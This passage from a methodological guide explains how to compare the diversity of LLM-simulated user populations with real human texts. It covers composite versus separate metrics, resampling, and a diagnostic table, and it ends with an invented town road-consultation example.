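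Recall is sensitive to stray texts because each agent's neighbourhood extends to one of its nearest neighbours, however far away that is. Suppose five residents' opinions lie at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a line, a thousand agents are all at 3, and each agent's neighbourhood extends to the nearest other agent. Recall is 0.2, because only the resident at 3 is inside an agent's neighbourhood. If one agent instead writes nonsense at position 20, its neighbourhood extends back to 3 and includes the residents at 3, 4 and 5. Recall triples to 0.6, while precision falls only to 0.999. Coverage, which uses neighbourhoods around the residents, is 0.6 in both cases.

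### One composite score or several separate ones

An average of fluency and variety can rise when a population gets worse. Suppose 100 agents write readable comments with an average self-BLEU of 0.80. Fluency, the share of readable comments, is 1, and variety, defined as one minus self-BLEU, is 0.20. If gibberish that shares no words with any other comment replaces 25 of these comments, each replacement has a self-BLEU of 0, and the average self-BLEU falls to about 0.60.

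| | Fluency | Variety | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| After | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

The arithmetic mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean rises. Researchers often choose the geometric mean because one very low score lowers it sharply. Here, variety was the low score, so the gibberish raised the geometric mean by increasing variety. The separate scores show that variety rose while quality fell.

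Zhou and colleagues evaluate simulators at three levels: agreement with real users' ranking of the assistants, similarity to the real population, and faithfulness to each individual. They report the score for each level alongside the geometric mean of all three. Their simulator based on Claude Sonnet 5 scored 47, 87 and 83, for a geometric mean of 70. SimulatorArena, an existing simulator, scored 57, 79 and 74, for a geometric mean of 69. A harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more, would reverse the order, with 67 for the Sonnet simulator and 69 for SimulatorArena.

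A composite is still useful for choosing one simulator, or for an automated search through thousands of prompts that requires a single number to optimize. It can also be more sensitive than its component scores if a fault shifts them all slightly in the same direction. When simulated users pursued the wrong goal, the average of Zhou and colleagues' three individual-level scores was lower than the control's in 70% of pairs (counting ties as half), compared with 67% for the best single score.

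The more scores are reported separately, the more likely one is to show a difference by chance. Zhou and colleagues report that their measures detected all ten faults, while four earlier sets of measures each detected at most six. But a fault counted as detected if any measure in the set passed, and the same researchers designed the faults and the measures. With ten independent measures that were insensitive to every fault, at least one would still pass by chance 22% of the time. Shahabi and colleagues corrected for this risk by requiring stronger evidence across their 24 tests.

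When a single ranking is unavoidable, a sensible compromise is to reject any population that falls outside the human range on a score the claim depends on, then rank the rest with a formula chosen in advance. The ranking is trustworthy only if other reasonable formulas give the same order. This advice is based on reasoning, and none of these studies tested it.

### A procedure for comparing populations

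1. State the claim and name the real people it concerns. "The agents raise as many different objections as residents do" calls for a count of objections, not self-BLEU. This step is reasoned advice.

2. Match the number of texts and their lengths. Researchers have tested this step: equal lengths changed the ranking of news summaries, and the effect of set size on self-BLEU follows from its formula.

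3. Split the human texts into random halves many times. Score each half for measures of one set, such as self-BLEU, and score one half against the other for measures that compare two sets. The results give the range to expect from people alone. Agents need the same set size. Zhou and colleagues tested a cutoff of this kind, which caught two faults fully and one about half the time.

4. Report wording, content, answers to fixed questions and predictability separately. Tests with planted differences and comparisons of real systems both show that these can disagree. No study has established one best set of measures for all four.

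5. Where agents write more than once, score variety within agents and between agents. Worked examples prove that pooled scores can hide the difference, and studies of chatrooms and chatbot users have found the two moving separately.

6. Damage a copy of the data and recalculate. Duplicating some replies should lower diversity. Replacing some with paraphrases of others should lower content diversity, while shuffling the words within replies should not raise it. A measure that fails a check can't support a claim about that kind of variety. Zhang and colleagues tested paraphrasing and shuffling on sets of four sentences. Using the checks routinely on simulated populations is reasoned advice.

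7. Estimate uncertainty by resampling agents, not posts or pairs. Suppose 50 agents write 20 posts each, and scores for posts by the same agent have a correlation of 0.5. The 1,000 posts then carry about as much information as 95 independent ones. Shahabi and colleagues resampled whole users for this reason.

8. Keep some measures out of any optimisation. Mehri and colleagues trained on feedback about individual conversations and used self-BLEU and the divergence only afterwards, which is how the conflict between them came to light. The principle is well supported elsewhere in statistics, but no study here compared simulators optimised with and without held-out measures.

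In the seventh step, the usual bootstrap inflates self-BLEU because it draws agents with replacement, so about 63% of the texts in each sample have an exact copy and score 1. Drawing random halves of the agents without replacement avoids this. For a simple average, the spread across halves is about equal to the standard error of the full set. Neither method measures how results vary with the choice of model or prompt, so a claim about simulated people in general also needs several models and prompts.

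### Reading disagreements between measures

The readings in this table are reasoned from the formulas and the studies above. No one has tested the table as a diagnostic tool.

| Pattern | Likely meaning | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU below the human range, perplexity above it | Incoherent or strained wording | Have people mark unreadable replies, then rescore the rest |
| Varied vocabulary, one stance | Agreement in different words | Count stances and reasons |
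| High self-BLEU, varied stances | A shared template | Compare openings with later passages |
| High average distance, low Vendi score | A few groups of near-copies | Count duplicates and clusters |
| Varied between agents, repetitive within them | Each agent has its own slogan | Compare repetition with that of real individuals |
| Varied within agents, alike between them | Every agent uses the same stock of ideas | Compare each agent's full output |
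| Varied text, narrow survey answers | Personas affect style more than choices | Compare answers with those of matching people |
| High precision, low recall | Realistic but too narrow | Find the human texts that no agent comes near |
| A known fault improves the score | Two errors cancel | Look at the parts of the score before and after |

Suppose 200 residents of a town comment on the new road, and the town compares their comments with those of two simulated populations of 200 agents each. Both populations use the same personas, but the second prompt also tells agents to be original. The town wants to know whether the agents' opinions are divided in the same way as the residents'. The text scores come from random sets of 100 comments of matched length, and all the numbers are invented.

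| | Residents (range over random halves) | Ordinary prompt | "Be original" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU-4 | 0.22–0.27 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| TF-IDF diversity | 0.88–0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Perplexity under an outside model | 31–36 | 14 | 78 |
| Readable comments | 96–98% | 100% | 81% |
| Support / oppose / undecided | 48 / 38 / 14% overall | 88 / 8 / 4% | 86 / 9 / 5% |
| Effective number of stances | 2.4–2.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

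The second population scores as more varied on all three text measures, but none of its scores is in the human range. Its self-BLEU is below that range and its perplexity is above it, which suggests incoherence, and the low share of readable comments confirms this. If the unreadable comments share no phrases with the others, removing them would raise self-BLEU only from 0.12 to about 0.15. The readable comments are therefore also less alike than residents' comments, probably because the agents are avoiding ordinary phrases.

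The second pattern in the table also applies, because the agents' vocabulary is more varied than the residents' but 86% of the agents support the road. The difference between 88% and 86% support is well within the margin of error of about seven points. The instruction to be original changed how the agents wrote but had no detectable effect on their support for the road.

The town cannot use either population to learn how opinion is divided. The ordinary prompt's comments are easier to read but just as one-sided. If the town wanted to test whether its software can sort unusually worded comments, the readable part of the second population would be more useful than the first population.
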